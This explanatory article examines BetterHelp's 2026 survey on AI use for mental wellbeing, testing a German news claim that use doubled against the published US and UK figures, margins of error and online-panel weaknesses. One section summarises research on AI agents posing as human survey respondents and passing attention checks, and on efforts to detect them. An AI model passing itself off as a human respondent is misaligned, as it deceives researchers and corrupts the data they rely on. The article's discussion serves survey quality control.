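# BetterHelp's 2026 survey on the use of AI for mental wellbeing

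## What did BetterHelp survey, and what was reported?

The online therapy company BetterHelp commissions and publishes the State of Stigma, a yearly survey of public attitudes to mental health care. It first appeared in May 2025. With the second round, from March 2026, BetterHelp began to publish figures on how many adults use artificial intelligence (AI) tools for mental or emotional difficulties, and how far people trust those tools compared with a human professional. In June 2026 a German-language news report cited a BetterHelp survey for the claim that the use of AI for mental wellbeing had doubled within a year, while reservations about chatbots as a substitute for therapy stayed high. BetterHelp's own figures for the United States and the United Kingdom show a smaller rise, to 15% of adults in each country.

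BetterHelp, which started in 2013, connects paying clients with human therapists by video, phone and live chat, and clients can write to their therapist between sessions. It therefore has a commercial interest in how the public compares therapists with chatbots. Its parent company is the telehealth firm Teladoc Health. In a May 2025 press release, *First-Ever ‘State of Stigma’ Report Reveals Global Support for Mental Health Care*, BetterHelp said its network had 35,000 licensed therapists and described itself as the world's largest online therapy service.

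### The 2025 and 2026 waves

The first wave, or round, of BetterHelp's repeated survey ran from 7 to 22 March 2025 and reached 16,500 people in 23 countries. According to BetterHelp's *The State of Stigma* (2025), the survey research firm Dynata drew the samples. There were 2,500 people in the United States, 1,000 each in the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, and 500 in each of the other 16 countries.

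The survey covered stigma, the negative attitudes that people meet, or expect to meet, when they have mental health difficulties or look for help. Respondents answered two standard symptom questionnaires, the GAD-7 for anxiety and the PHQ-9 for depression. They also reported which kinds of help they had used and rated a long list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Nearly three in four agreed that it is wise to seek support even if nothing is wrong, and nearly six in ten agreed that societal attitudes discourage people from seeking help.

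The appendix to the 2025 report prints the wording of many questions. For the two statements just quoted, respondents were asked how much they thought "others in your community" agreed. BetterHelp presents the answers as the respondents' own beliefs, but some people may have reported what they thought their neighbors believed. The label "T3B" beside many results also suggests that the company counted the top three points of the scale as agreement, so a 4 out of 6 would count the same as a 6. Neither the report nor its list of questions mentions the use of AI.

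The second wave ran from 6 to 19 March 2026. Instead of one worldwide report, BetterHelp published national editions for the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in May 2026, each based on answers from 2,000 adults. A footnote in the German edition, BetterHelp's *Mentales Wohlbefinden in Deutschland* (2026), shows that the company also surveyed people in Austria, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. That edition credits Dynata with collecting, analyzing and validating the data, while the US and UK editions name no research firm.

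| | 2025 report | US edition 2026 | UK edition 2026 | German edition 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16,500 in 23 countries | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Dates | 7–22 March 2025 | 6–19 March 2026 | 6–19 March 2026 | 6–19 March 2026 |
| Research firm named | Dynata | none | none | Dynata |
| Adults using AI for mental health support | no figure | 15% | 15% | no figure |
| Would never trust AI more than a professional | no figure | 74% | 72% | no figure |

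Between the waves, the British sample grew from 1,000 to 2,000 people and the American sample shrank from 2,500 to 2,000. Year-to-year changes are therefore differences between two sets of respondents. BetterHelp does not claim to have followed the same people over time.

Although 1,000 people in Germany took part in the 2025 wave, Jan Belke, who manages BetterHelp's business in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, introduces the German edition as the company's first study of the subject there. Belke may mean that it is the first edition devoted to Germany. It gives no comparisons with the year before.

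### What the 2026 editions report about AI

The US edition of BetterHelp's *How We're Really Doing* (2026) reports that 15% of adults "currently use AI for mental health support", up six percentage points from a year earlier. The UK edition, which has the same title, also reports 15%, up five points. In the United States, 74% said they would never trust AI more than a licensed professional, and in the United Kingdom, 72% said the same about a qualified professional.

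BetterHelp describes the 15% in two ways. In the two editions, it is the share of people who use AI for this purpose now. On the company's American and British web pages about the survey, it is the share who "have used" AI for this purpose, which would include anyone who tried it once and stopped. The US edition gives a separate figure for that larger group, a national average of 17% who have used AI for mental health support, so the 15% is better read as current use, at least for the United States.

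It is also uncertain what respondents had in mind when they answered. Unlike the 2025 report, the 2026 editions do not reproduce the questions, and BetterHelp does not define "AI for mental health support". In the US edition the company mentions AI assistants that help with anxious thoughts at night, mental health apps, and "clinically integrated tools". These are quite different products:

- A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a conversational AI that its developer built for any subject. It can write a cover letter or explain a tax form, and it will also respond to someone who describes a panic attack, but its developer did not build it as a treatment.
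- A purpose-built chatbot is a conversational AI that its developer designed for mental health. Many follow an established method such as cognitive behavioral therapy, which trains people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behavior. Researchers have tested some of these products in trials.
- Hybrid care joins AI tools to the work of a human professional. A client might see a therapist every week and use a chatbot for exercises in between.

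Someone who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before a job interview and someone who works through a structured program in a therapy app could both have answered yes. This may not matter much for counting users, but it matters for judging whether they benefited. *KI-Chatbots Ersatz oder Ergänzung in der mentalen Gesundheit von jungen Menschen*, an article on chatbots and young people's mental health from Germany's federal agency for youth media protection, cites a 2025 study in which chatbots based on cognitive behavioral therapy reduced depression and loneliness among Chinese students. That finding cannot be assumed to apply to the users in BetterHelp's survey, many of whom may never have used such a chatbot.

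A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If use rises from 9% to 15%, it has gone up by 6 percentage points, but the group of users has grown by 67%. According to BetterHelp's US edition, the share of Americans who believe that society discourages people from seeking help rose by 13 percentage points to 74%. BetterHelp's US web page mistakenly calls this "a 13% increase". The earlier share must have been 61%, so it grew by about 21%.

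BetterHelp reports that 81% in the United Kingdom saw a positive effect on problems such as stress, sleep and relationships. This must be a share of those who use AI for their mental health, since they make up only 15% of adults, or about 300 people in a sample of 2,000. About 243 people, or about 12% of the whole sample, would then have reported a benefit. BetterHelp gives the trust figures of 74% and 72% without restricting them to users, so they seem to cover everyone in the survey, including the large majority who do not use AI for their mental health.

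### The German news report of June 2026

*Trotz hoher Nachfrage* (2026), a news report on the financial news portal FinanzNachrichten, makes three claims of unequal standing in its headline and summary. The headline translates as "Despite high demand, reservations about chatbots as a substitute for therapy remain high". The summary cites a BetterHelp survey as finding that the use of AI for mental wellbeing has doubled from the previous year, and adds that human counselors are not becoming superfluous, "quite the contrary".

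Only the doubling is explicitly attributed to the survey. It is a numerical claim, so readers can check it against what BetterHelp has published. The summary does not name a country. The German edition would be the obvious source for a German audience, but it contains no figure on AI use. The US and UK editions have four chapters, including "The Rise of AI Support", while the German edition has three and leaves out that chapter.

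Still, there are signs that BetterHelp collected German answers on the subject. On the cover of the German edition, BetterHelp mentions responses about "digital offerings" that affect mental wellbeing. A stray page header refers to a chapter on how such offerings are changing support, but no such chapter follows. In the UK edition, BetterHelp compares British worries about AI with those in the European Union, such as the loss of human connection (78% against 68%), so it must have asked people in EU countries about AI. A German or European figure for AI use may well exist outside the published editions. The doubling could be based on that figure, or it could be a loose description of the rises in the United States and the United Kingdom.

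The claim that reservations remain high is easier to match with the published results. About seven in ten adults would never trust AI more than a professional, so "high" is fair. "Remain" is harder to support because it implies an earlier measurement. BetterHelp gives a change from the previous year for the use of AI but not for trust in it, and the 2025 report has no result on trust in AI to compare against. The survey statement is also about relative trust, while the headline is about substituting AI for therapy. A person can trust a therapist more than a chatbot and still use the chatbot instead of therapy because it is free or because the waiting list for a therapist is long.

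An opinion survey can't establish that human counselors are not becoming superfluous, because that is a judgment about the future of a profession. The claim reads like the reporter's conclusion or the company's message. In the closest published result, only 46% of respondents in the United States and 50% in the United Kingdom think AI therapy services work best in combination with a medical professional's care. BetterHelp argues for this combination, which it calls "continuous care", in its closing chapter, and the news summary may echo that argument.

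The "high demand" in the headline is a matter of judgment too. Fifteen percent is roughly one adult in seven.

### Counseling and psychotherapy in Germany

The German report also mixes two terms. Its headline presents chatbots as a substitute for *Therapie*, but its summary describes *Berater:innen*, or counselors, as still needed. Therapy and counseling are different services in Germany, although the words overlap in everyday English.

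Psychotherapy is health care. In a statement on ChatGPT and psychotherapy, the researcher Lasse Sander said its aim is to reduce the symptoms of a mental illness. Sander therefore does not count even couples therapy as psychotherapy. People who practice under the title *Psychotherapeut* need a state license. The Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe, a German foundation for people with depression, advises patients to turn to family doctors, psychiatrists and psychological psychotherapists. For those who also want digital help, it recommends officially approved health apps that doctors can prescribe and its own online program.

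*Psychologische Beratung*, or psychological counseling, covers conversations about stress, relationships, work or a difficult decision. It does not require a diagnosis, and the word *Berater* does not by itself mean that someone is licensed to treat illness. BetterHelp offers this service in Germany, and its German sales page asks visitors whether they want psychological counseling individually or as a couple. BetterHelp's German edition refers to nearly 1,000 counselors based in the country, each with at least three years of professional experience, while its American and British material refers to licensed or qualified therapists.

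So the human professional in the survey differs by country. Americans compared AI with a "licensed professional" and Britons with a "qualified professional", while the German news summary defends the future of counselors. A German reader who used the 74% or the 72% to judge chatbots against *Beratung* (counseling) would be reading too much into them, because BetterHelp based both figures on a different comparison. The difference also affects what a chatbot might replace, since talking to one about stress at work instead of a counselor is a smaller step than relying on one to treat a depressive illness.

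## Did the use of AI for mental wellbeing double?

BetterHelp's published figures do not show a doubling. They imply that the share of adults using AI for mental health support grew by about two thirds in the United States and by half in the United Kingdom between March 2025 and March 2026. Use may have doubled in another country that BetterHelp surveyed, but the company's US, UK and German editions contain no figure showing this, and the source of the doubling claim in *Trotz hoher Nachfrage* is unknown.

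### The year-on-year calculation

Reported use of AI for mental wellbeing rose but did not double in either the US or the UK edition. BetterHelp gives the 2026 share and the change in percentage points but leaves out the 2025 share. In the US edition, the share rose six points to 15%, so the 2025 share was 9% and the 2026 share was 1.67 times as large. In the UK edition, it rose five points to 15%, so the 2025 share was 10% and the 2026 share was 1.5 times as large.

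| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Share in March 2026 | 15% | 15% |
| Reported change | +6 points | +5 points |
| Implied share in March 2025 | 9% | 10% |
| Ratio of 2026 to 2025 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Range of the ratio from rounding alone | 1.55–1.81 | 1.41–1.61 |
| 95% range of the ratio from sampling error alone | 1.42–1.96 | 1.21–1.86 |
| Share in 2026 if use had doubled | 18% | 20% |

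Rounding cannot turn the reported increase in either country into a doubling. BetterHelp publishes whole numbers, so 15% could mean anything from 14.5% to just under 15.5%, and a rise of six points could mean anything from 5.5 to just under 6.5. The ratio of this year's share to last year's is highest when this year's share is lowest and the rise is largest. For the United States, that means 14.5% now against 8% a year earlier, a ratio of 1.81. BetterHelp may instead have rounded each year's share before subtracting, which would widen the ranges slightly, to 1.53–1.82 for the United States and 1.38–1.63 for the United Kingdom.

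### Sampling error

The calculation so far applies only to the people who answered the survey. An estimate for all adults must also allow for chance, because another 2,000 people drawn in the same way would have given slightly different answers. In a comparison between years, chance affects both samples.

The 2025 samples matter most here because they contained fewer users. If 9% of the 2,500 Americans and 10% of the 1,000 Britons surveyed that year were users, that would be about 225 Americans and 100 Britons. The 2026 samples would have included about 300 users in each country.

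Chance probably doesn't explain the rise itself. With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points for the six-point American increase and about 2.4 points for the five-point British increase. Even at the low end of these ranges, use rose by about four points in the United States and by between two and three in the United Kingdom.

The uncertainty about the ratio is greater. A standard approximation takes the logarithm of the ratio and calculates its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, as

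√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two years and n₁ and n₂ the sample sizes. For the United States, this is the square root of 0.91/225 + 0.85/300, or 0.083. Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% range of 1.42 to 1.96. The same steps for the United Kingdom give 1.21 to 1.86. A doubling is just outside the American range and somewhat further outside the British one.

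Combining the most favorable rounding with sampling error raises the upper limits to about 2.15 for the United States and 2.02 for the United Kingdom. Weighting could also widen the ranges. Survey companies often count some respondents more heavily than others to match the population, which usually makes results less precise. BetterHelp does not mention weighting in the 2026 editions, but if weighting increased the variance (the square of the standard error) by about a quarter, the American range would reach 2. The formula also assumes that BetterHelp drew its respondents at random, which is doubtful for a commercial survey panel.

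So use among all American or British adults probably did not double, though it could have. The German news summary presents the doubling as a survey result, but the survey did not find a doubling in either country.

### The stated margin of error

BetterHelp puts the margin of error below 2% in all three 2026 editions, which is slightly too optimistic. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of people. With 2,000 people, the margin is 2.2 percentage points for a result of 50% and 1.6 points for a result of 15%.

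The claimed margin of error of less than two points therefore holds only for results below about 30% or above about 70%. It is correct for the 15% who use AI, and narrowly correct for the 74% of Americans and 72% of Britons who would never trust AI more than a professional. It is wrong for the 46% and 50% who think AI therapy services work best alongside a medical professional's care. BetterHelp would have needed just over 2,400 people in each country for every result to have a margin below two points.

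BetterHelp was more careful in its 2025 appendix, which gave a separate margin of error for almost every result, with ±3% for countries where it surveyed 1,000 people and ±2% for the 2,500 Americans. These match the formula for a 95% confidence level after rounding. By that formula, a sample of 2,000 would have a rounded margin of ±2%, not less than 2%. The 2026 claim of less than 2% would be true at a 90% confidence level, where more results fall outside the margin by chance, but the 2026 editions do not give a level.

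A difference of a fifth of a point hardly matters. Printing a single margin on the cover is more misleading, since readers may apply it to every figure in the report. For example, the finding that 81% reported a positive effect is based on only about 300 British users, so its margin is about 4.4 points. The cover margin also doesn't apply to the changes from the previous year, which have wider margins than the 15% figure.

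### The unpublished 2025 shares

The 2025 report contains no result on AI, so the 2025 shares of 9% and 10% can only be worked out by subtraction. The ratio is very sensitive to these shares. Use would have doubled exactly if the 2025 share had been 7.5% in both countries, which would have meant about 37 fewer users among the 2,500 Americans and 25 fewer among the 1,000 Britons.

Some of BetterHelp's 2025 results are public, which allows a partial check of its other year-on-year changes, and the result is not reassuring. BetterHelp reports that 85% in the 2026 US edition consider it wise to seek support, up 12 points, and 84% in the UK edition, up six points. Those changes imply 2025 figures of 73% and 78%. But in the 2025 report's country comparison, only about half of Americans and Britons agreed that seeking support is wise even if nothing is wrong.

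The most likely explanation is that BetterHelp counted agreement in two ways. The 2025 report also gives a worldwide figure of nearly three in four for the same statement, which is too high to be an average of the countries in the comparison, because none is above 74% and many are close to 50%. BetterHelp may have used a stricter definition of agreement for the country comparison than for the worldwide figure and the 2026 editions. In that case, the 2026 comparisons could still be sound.

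AI use is simpler to measure than agreement on a six-point scale, so this mistake may not affect it. But the example shows that readers cannot assume the "last year" figures in BetterHelp's comparisons match the ones printed last year, and BetterHelp printed no figure for AI use that year.

### Current use and past use

The measure also shifts between the 15% of Americans whom BetterHelp counts as current users and the 17% who have ever used AI for mental wellbeing. Both figures could be right, in which case nearly nine in ten people who had ever used it this way were still doing so, and only about 40 of the 2,000 respondents had stopped.

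The two figures may differ because 15% counts only current users and 17% also includes past users. In its 2025 survey, BetterHelp asked which kinds of help people "have used in the past or are currently using", and let them answer "Yes, currently" or "Yes, previously". It reported only current use for some results and combined the two answers for others. BetterHelp may have added AI to the same list in 2026, but it has not published those questions, so this is a guess.

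Changing from one measure to the other between years can create the appearance of growth that never took place. For example, BetterHelp reported in 2025 that 16% of people in the United Kingdom were currently in therapy. In the 2026 edition, under the label "Attending therapy", it gave 29% for men and 38% for women. It is much more likely that the later figures include people who had therapy in the past than that therapy more than doubled in a year.

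The same mistake could make AI use in the US appear to have nearly doubled. Dividing the 17% who have ever used AI by the 9% implied for the year before gives 1.89, which a writer might round to double. The comparison is invalid if the 9% refers to current use, as the US edition suggests.

BetterHelp's British web page describes the five-point rise as a rise in people who "have used" AI, not in current users. This matters because the share of people who have ever tried something rarely falls, since someone who gives up after one attempt still counts. Current use can fall, and is a better guide to whether people find the tools worth returning to. But BetterHelp does not specify what period "currently" covers, so it could mean this week or at some point this year.

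### The British age groups

The discrepancy is larger in the United Kingdom. BetterHelp reports that 35% of Generation Z, 32% of Millennials, 12% of Generation X and 7% of baby boomers use AI for mental health support. Together, the four groups should average roughly the national figure of 15%, but their average is considerably higher.

The exact average depends on how many people belong to each generation. BetterHelp does not publish the age mix of its British sample, but the 2025 report contains the American one, which can serve as a rough substitute:

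| Generation | Share of the 2025 US sample | British AI use in 2026 | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 18% | 35% | 6.4 points |
| Millennials | 29% | 32% | 9.2 points |
| Generation X | 26% | 12% | 3.1 points |
| Baby boomers | 27% | 7% | 1.9 points |
| Total | 100% | | 20.6% |

Weighting the generations by their counts across all 23 countries in the 2025 survey gives an average of 21.2%. British population figures would give a somewhat different result, but a moderate change in the weights would not bring the average down to 15%. Applying the Millennials' rate of 32% to both younger generations and the boomers' rate of 7% to all older adults would lower the average. Even then, it would fall to 15% only if Generation Z and Millennials together made up no more than 32% of the sample. They made up 47% of the American sample.

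Sampling error cannot explain this, because BetterHelp presents the total and the age groups as results from the same survey. The 15% may cover current users, while the age figures cover everyone who has ever used AI. This would fit the two American measures, but those differ by only two points, while the gap in the United Kingdom would have to be between five and six points.

There is also some evidence against it. Next to the AI figures for each generation, BetterHelp states that 44% of Generation Z and 13% of boomers speak with friends about their mental health. Elsewhere in the same edition, it reports that 58% of men and 73% of women confide in friends. If these figures used the same measure, nearly every Millennial and member of Generation X would have to confide in friends. The company seems to have used a narrow measure for the generations, perhaps current use, and a broader one for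 men and women. If the AI figures for the generations also use the narrow measure, they should match the 15%, but they do not.

BetterHelp may also have asked only some respondents, such as those who reported symptoms, or its British sample may have been much older than the adult population. One of the numbers could be wrong. It is impossible to tell without the questions and the number of people on which each percentage is based.

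The average of the age groups, 20.6%, is about twice the 10% implied for 2025. Comparing these two figures is the only way to get a doubling from the published British data. But BetterHelp does not report a national share of 20% or 21%, and the calculation compares an average of the age groups in one year with a total reported differently in the other.

### Where the claim could have come from

The most plausible source of the doubling claim is an unpublished figure for Germany. BetterHelp surveyed 1,000 people there in 2025, so it could have compared the two years, although the 2026 German edition gives no comparisons with the previous year. The wording of the news summary weakly supports this explanation. It uses the terms *mentales Wohlbefinden* (mental wellbeing) and *Berater:innen* (counselors), as BetterHelp does throughout its German edition, while the American and British editions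 use "mental health support" and "therapists". The reporter may have worked from a German press text by the company, but both terms are common enough in German that the match could be a coincidence.

Among other European countries, BetterHelp surveyed France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain in both 2025 and 2026. It surveyed Austria and Switzerland in 2026 but not in 2025, so it had no earlier results of its own to compare for those two. An average for the European Union would be harder to interpret, because the 2025 group included Italy and Sweden, which are not among the European countries named in the German edition of 2026. Some of the change in that average could come from the different mix of countries.

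In the UK edition, BetterHelp says British use of AI for everyday pressures is higher than in the EU, but it does not report what share of EU adults use AI for their mental health. If the EU share is lower, it would take a smaller rise in percentage points to double. For example, a five-point rise would double a share of 5%, while the British share rose by five points and increased by only half.

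Such a figure may also not exist. The company's summaries contain other errors. A graphic on BetterHelp's US page gives 78% as the share who believe society discourages people from seeking help, but the figure in the US edition is 74%, and 78% is the share who are not accessing mental health care. The same graphic appears on BetterHelp's UK page, where the correct figure would be 67%. A similar mix-up, or a journalist's loose paraphrase of "up six points", could have turned a rise of half or two thirds into a doubling.

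BetterHelp's writing about American use suggests that the company did not see a doubling there. *Why People Are Using AI for Mental Health*, an undated article on its website, opens by saying that more Americans than ever turn to a chatbot before calling a therapist's office. It also describes the shift as accelerating, which would take at least three annual figures to show, not two. Yet the only figures it gives for the size of the increase are the 15% and the six points. Since BetterHelp was willing to describe the trend this strongly, it would probably have written "doubled" if its American data had allowed it.

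If BetterHelp publishes a German figure, the starting share will matter as much as the ratio. Suppose that use in Germany rose from 6% of 1,000 people surveyed in the first year to 12% of 2,000 in the second. The news report would be right that the survey found a doubling. But only about 60 people in the first year would have reported using AI for mental wellbeing, and the 95% range for the ratio among all German adults would run from about 1.5 to 2.6.

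## How reliable is a panel survey paid for by a therapy company?

BetterHelp's survey is more reliable as evidence that the use of AI for mental health support is growing than as an estimate of how many adults use it. The respondents probably came from an online panel, whose members differ from other adults in ways that a margin of error does not account for. BetterHelp also left out details that readers would need in order to check the 2026 results, and it has a commercial interest in both human therapy and AI.

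### How an online panel works

An opt-in online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. BetterHelp does not describe its sample in these terms, but Dynata, which drew the 2025 samples, is a large operator of such panels. A typical panel survey has five steps:

1. The panel company recruits members through advertisements, apps, shopping sites and loyalty programs. New members enter their age, sex, region and other details.
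2. For each survey, the company invites suitable members, who answer in return for points, vouchers or a little cash.
3. Quotas fix how many people of each age, sex and region may take part. Once a group is full, the software turns away anyone else who belongs to it.
4. The company removes people who answered too fast, failed a test question or took part twice.
5. Analysts weight the remaining answers. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers gets a weight of 2.

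Quotas and weights correct only for the traits they are based on. Suppose half of people in their sixties are heavy internet users, and 10% of heavy users but only 2% of the others use AI for mental health support. The true share for that age group is 6%. If heavy users make up 80% of the panel members in their sixties, the survey will show 8.4%, and weighting by age will not correct the error.

Online panels may overstate the use of digital tools because they exclude people without internet access, and those who join are used to apps, accounts and typing personal details into a screen. Someone willing to tell a survey website about panic attacks in return for a voucher may also be more willing to tell a chatbot. The size of this effect in BetterHelp's survey is unknown, but its 15% is lower than the 46% that the insurer AXA reported for British use in 2026, according to EAPA's *Why do 42%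 of people trust AI more* (2026).

A margin of error measures only the chance variation between random samples, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. Nobody knows how likely a given adult is to join a panel, so the margin can't show how reliable this survey is. Surveying 20,000 people instead of 2,000 would cut the calculated margin to about 0.7 points, but the sample would still contain too many heavy internet users.

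### Careless, false and automated answers

Panel members earn more by finishing more surveys, so some rush and some lie to qualify. In a 2022 experiment by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share is practically zero.

False answers of this kind matter most for uncommon behavior and for young adults, and the AI figures involve both. BetterHelp reports its highest British rate, 35%, for Generation Z, and some of those respondents may tick "yes" to almost anything.

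Cleaning the data does not reliably solve the problem. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) summarizes an audit by Pinzon-Espitia (2024), which examined 31 methods that commercial panels use against fraud and found none adequate. In some panels, the share of completed surveys that were usable fell from roughly 75% in 2021 to 10% in 2024. These figures are not an estimate for Dynata.

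AI programs can now fill in surveys too. The same summary covers Westwood (2025), whose AI agents passed conventional attention checks, which are questions that only a careful reader should get right, 99.8% of the time. Westwood also reported that more than a third of respondents on Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, admitted using AI to write open-ended answers.

Westwood's experiment shows that agents can pass as people, but not how often they do, and researchers disagree about that. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) cites a reply to Westwood that questions the evidence that contamination is "real and substantial". In tests for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), browser agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities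 and Data Quality Control* (2026) adds that different models struggle with different parts of attention checks, so a mix of checks may catch more agents.

In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) compared AI-generated answers to three real surveys with human ones. Existing detectors readily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than guessing when an AI agent imitated a whole respondent. A method that combined several behavioral clues scored 0.14 higher than the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

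Most of the published BetterHelp questions use rating scales or tick boxes, so a detector for machine-written text would have little text to analyze. BetterHelp does not report which checks it or Dynata applied in 2026, or how many respondents they removed.

### Why the trend is safer than the level

A bias that stays the same from year to year distorts a change in percentage points much less than the level. Suppose 6% of the American respondents in both years ticked boxes at random, and so said "yes" to AI half the time. They would have added three points to each year's result. Without them, use would have risen from 6.4% to 12.8% instead of from 9% to 15%, a rise of 6.4 points instead of 6.

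The ratio is less robust. In this example it goes from 1.67 to exactly 2, so a small, steady share of random answers could have hidden a real doubling in the United States. In the United Kingdom, 10% of respondents would have to answer at random to hide a doubling. This is another reason not to treat "two thirds" or "half" as precise.

The bias may also have changed. AI agents became more capable between March 2025 and March 2026, and people who let a chatbot fill in their surveys are probably more likely than others to use one for advice. If random answers had increased from 2% to 6% of the American sample, the real rise would have been 4.6 points, from 8.2% to 12.8%. A change of research firm could have a similar effect.

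### What the 2026 editions leave out

Without the 2026 questions, even simple results are hard to interpret. For example, if BetterHelp again counted the top three points of a six-point scale as agreement, the 74% of Americans who said they would never trust AI more than a professional may include people who only slightly agreed.

BetterHelp also does not mention weighting or explain what its US web page means by "nationally representative". The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), which also has an interest in human therapy, gave more detail about its own survey. *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health* (BACP, 2026) includes a note with the survey dates, the source of the 5,058 respondents (YouGov's online panel) and a statement that the results were weighted to represent the country. An opt-in panel has the same basic weaknesses whoever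 pays for it, but readers of the BACP survey at least know where the respondents came from.

For several results, BetterHelp does not state the base, the group from which a percentage is taken. Its US edition reports that 18% of men turn to AI for mental health support and that 14% of men use AI for substance abuse or addiction. If both were shares of all men, more than three quarters of the men who use AI for support would be seeking help with addiction. The 14% more likely refers to male AI users, which would make it about 2.5% of all men, or about 25 people in the sample.

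It is also unclear which group BetterHelp's figure on the cost of therapy describes. Its US web page gives 52% as the share of Americans who cite cost as a barrier. Its article on why people use AI gives the same 52% as a share of Americans who are not seeking therapy, but runs two sentences together, so these people seem to be praising free tools rather than citing cost.

Publishing the bases, meaning the number of people behind each percentage, would help readers find mistakes, though it would not prevent them. In the appendix to its 2025 report, BetterHelp gives a base of 2,087 Americans who had experienced difficulties but had not sought mental health care. But in the same report, 27% of the 2,500 Americans surveyed were in therapy at the time, which leaves only about 1,825 who were not. Part of the discrepancy may come from people in religious counseling, which BetterHelp counted as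 therapy, who said they had not used mental health care. The base still looks too large, especially since the British one was only 333 out of 1,000.

BetterHelp used those two bases to report a prominent result, that Britons were nearly twice as likely as Americans to avoid therapy because of stigma. If the American base was too large, the American percentage would be too low, which would exaggerate the difference between the countries.

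The 78% mistakenly shown on the US web page is one of several mismatches with the US edition:

| Result | US edition 2026 | US web page |
|---|---|---|
| Society discourages seeking help | 74% | 78% in the banner, 74% further down |
| Seeking care might harm job or career | 25% | 33% |
| Anxiety in the past two weeks | 77% of men, 82% of women | 77% of "Americans" in one answer, 77% of men in another |
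| What 85% agreed with | Seeking support is wise | Mental health support is "essential" |

The 33% for career worries may apply only to people with jobs, or BetterHelp may have copied it from the share who do not believe therapy will help, which is also 33%. None of these mismatches changes the 15% for AI use, but they suggest that nobody carefully compared the web page with the report, so the report is the safer source for figures.

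### BetterHelp's interest in the results

BetterHelp sells human therapy, so it benefits if people trust therapists more than chatbots. Its US web page places "Start Therapy" buttons among the survey results. BetterHelp argues in the article on AI use that a licensed therapist "remains central" to anything beyond coping with a rough week, and then recommends its own service.

In the article, BetterHelp holds AI tools to a stricter standard than its own therapy. It reasonably points out that the evidence for AI tools is limited and lacks long-term data, but it supports its own therapy with results from its users, 62% of whom reached "full remission". In the 2025 report, BetterHelp defined remission as a score below 10 on the depression or anxiety questionnaire, which still allows mild symptoms. There was also no comparison group to show how many users would have improved without therapy.

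But BetterHelp also has reasons to welcome the use of AI. In the US edition, it promotes "a new clinically governed model, powered by AI" and sees an opportunity to "define this next standard for global mental health care". The most convenient result for such a company would be that many people use AI but few trust it on its own, and BetterHelp presents its findings this way.

The choice of questions may have favored BetterHelp. One chart in the US and UK editions has what appears to be a survey question above it, asking what would be better coming from AI and what from a hybrid of AI and a therapist, with no option for a therapist alone. Yet BetterHelp writes in both editions that people prefer therapists for discretion and emotional nuance, and in the article that AI users "consistently chose human therapists over AI". Unless it asked another question that it has not published, BetterHelp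 has treated a preference for the hybrid as a preference for therapists.

The AI features BetterHelp describes are more modest than its language about a new model. In a September 2026 press release, BetterHelp (2026) describes optional tools that help therapists draft treatment plans, progress notes and intake assessments. Therapists must approve the text before it enters a client's record. In the UK edition, BetterHelp also mentions unspecified AI features that support clients, and states that its AI is not meant to diagnose, treat or make clinical decisions.

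BetterHelp's comparison of AI and therapists on privacy deserves particular caution. The chart treats "Privacy/Anonymity" as a single item, but in the article BetterHelp lists anonymity as a reason to prefer AI and privacy as a reason to prefer a therapist. Talking to a human therapist does not guarantee privacy if the platform shares the data, and BetterHelp does not mention its own record. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused BetterHelp of sharing sensitive health data with companies such as Facebook and Snapchat for advertising after promising to keep it private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and did not admit wrongdoing.

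The company is also under financial pressure. Its revenue fell 9% in 2025 to $950.4 million, as Healthcare Dive reported, and its adjusted earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization fell 46%. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue fell 12% from a year earlier and average paying users fell 11% to 346,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Teladoc Health trims 2026 revenue forecast amid challenges with BetterHelp insurance shift* (2026). Teladoc, BetterHelp's parent company, expects BetterHelp's 2026 revenue to be between $770 million and $830 million.

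Teladoc's management gives reasons other than chatbots for BetterHelp's falling revenue. It says that clients want to pay through health insurance instead of out of pocket, and that demand for insured sessions grew faster than the number of therapists who could provide them. For 2025, it also mentioned weak consumer spending and its own decision to advertise less. In its annual report for 2025, Teladoc names Grow Therapy, Headway, Rula, Spring Health and Talkspace as examples of BetterHelp's competitors, but no maker of AI chatbots. Management may be underestimating competition from chatbots, but we can't tell from the revenue figures alone.

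The annual report shows why a survey like this is useful to BetterHelp. The company finds clients mainly by marketing directly to the public, and Teladoc expects growth from new services in local languages outside the United States. A national report on mental wellbeing can get BetterHelp into the news in a country such as Germany, where most people may not know the brand.

### What an outside research firm can vouch for

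None of this makes the results false. Dynata, the independent firm that BetterHelp credits with the German data, probably ran the US and UK surveys too, since all three took place on the same dates. Dynata would have little to gain from inventing answers for one client.

BetterHelp also published results that do not help it sell therapy. In the UK edition, 45% of people who had used AI for mental health support considered it more effective for talking through emotions. The reported rise to 15% is also smaller than one would expect if BetterHelp had wanted to exaggerate the spread of AI.

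An outside firm can confirm what respondents answered, but it can't make an opt-in panel representative, and the client usually decides what to ask and which results to publish. Selective reporting is a bigger concern here than fabrication. BetterHelp asked Europeans about AI but left the subject out of its German edition, and the public can't tell whether the reason was the results, the local market or a lack of space.

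## What do other surveys say about use and growth?

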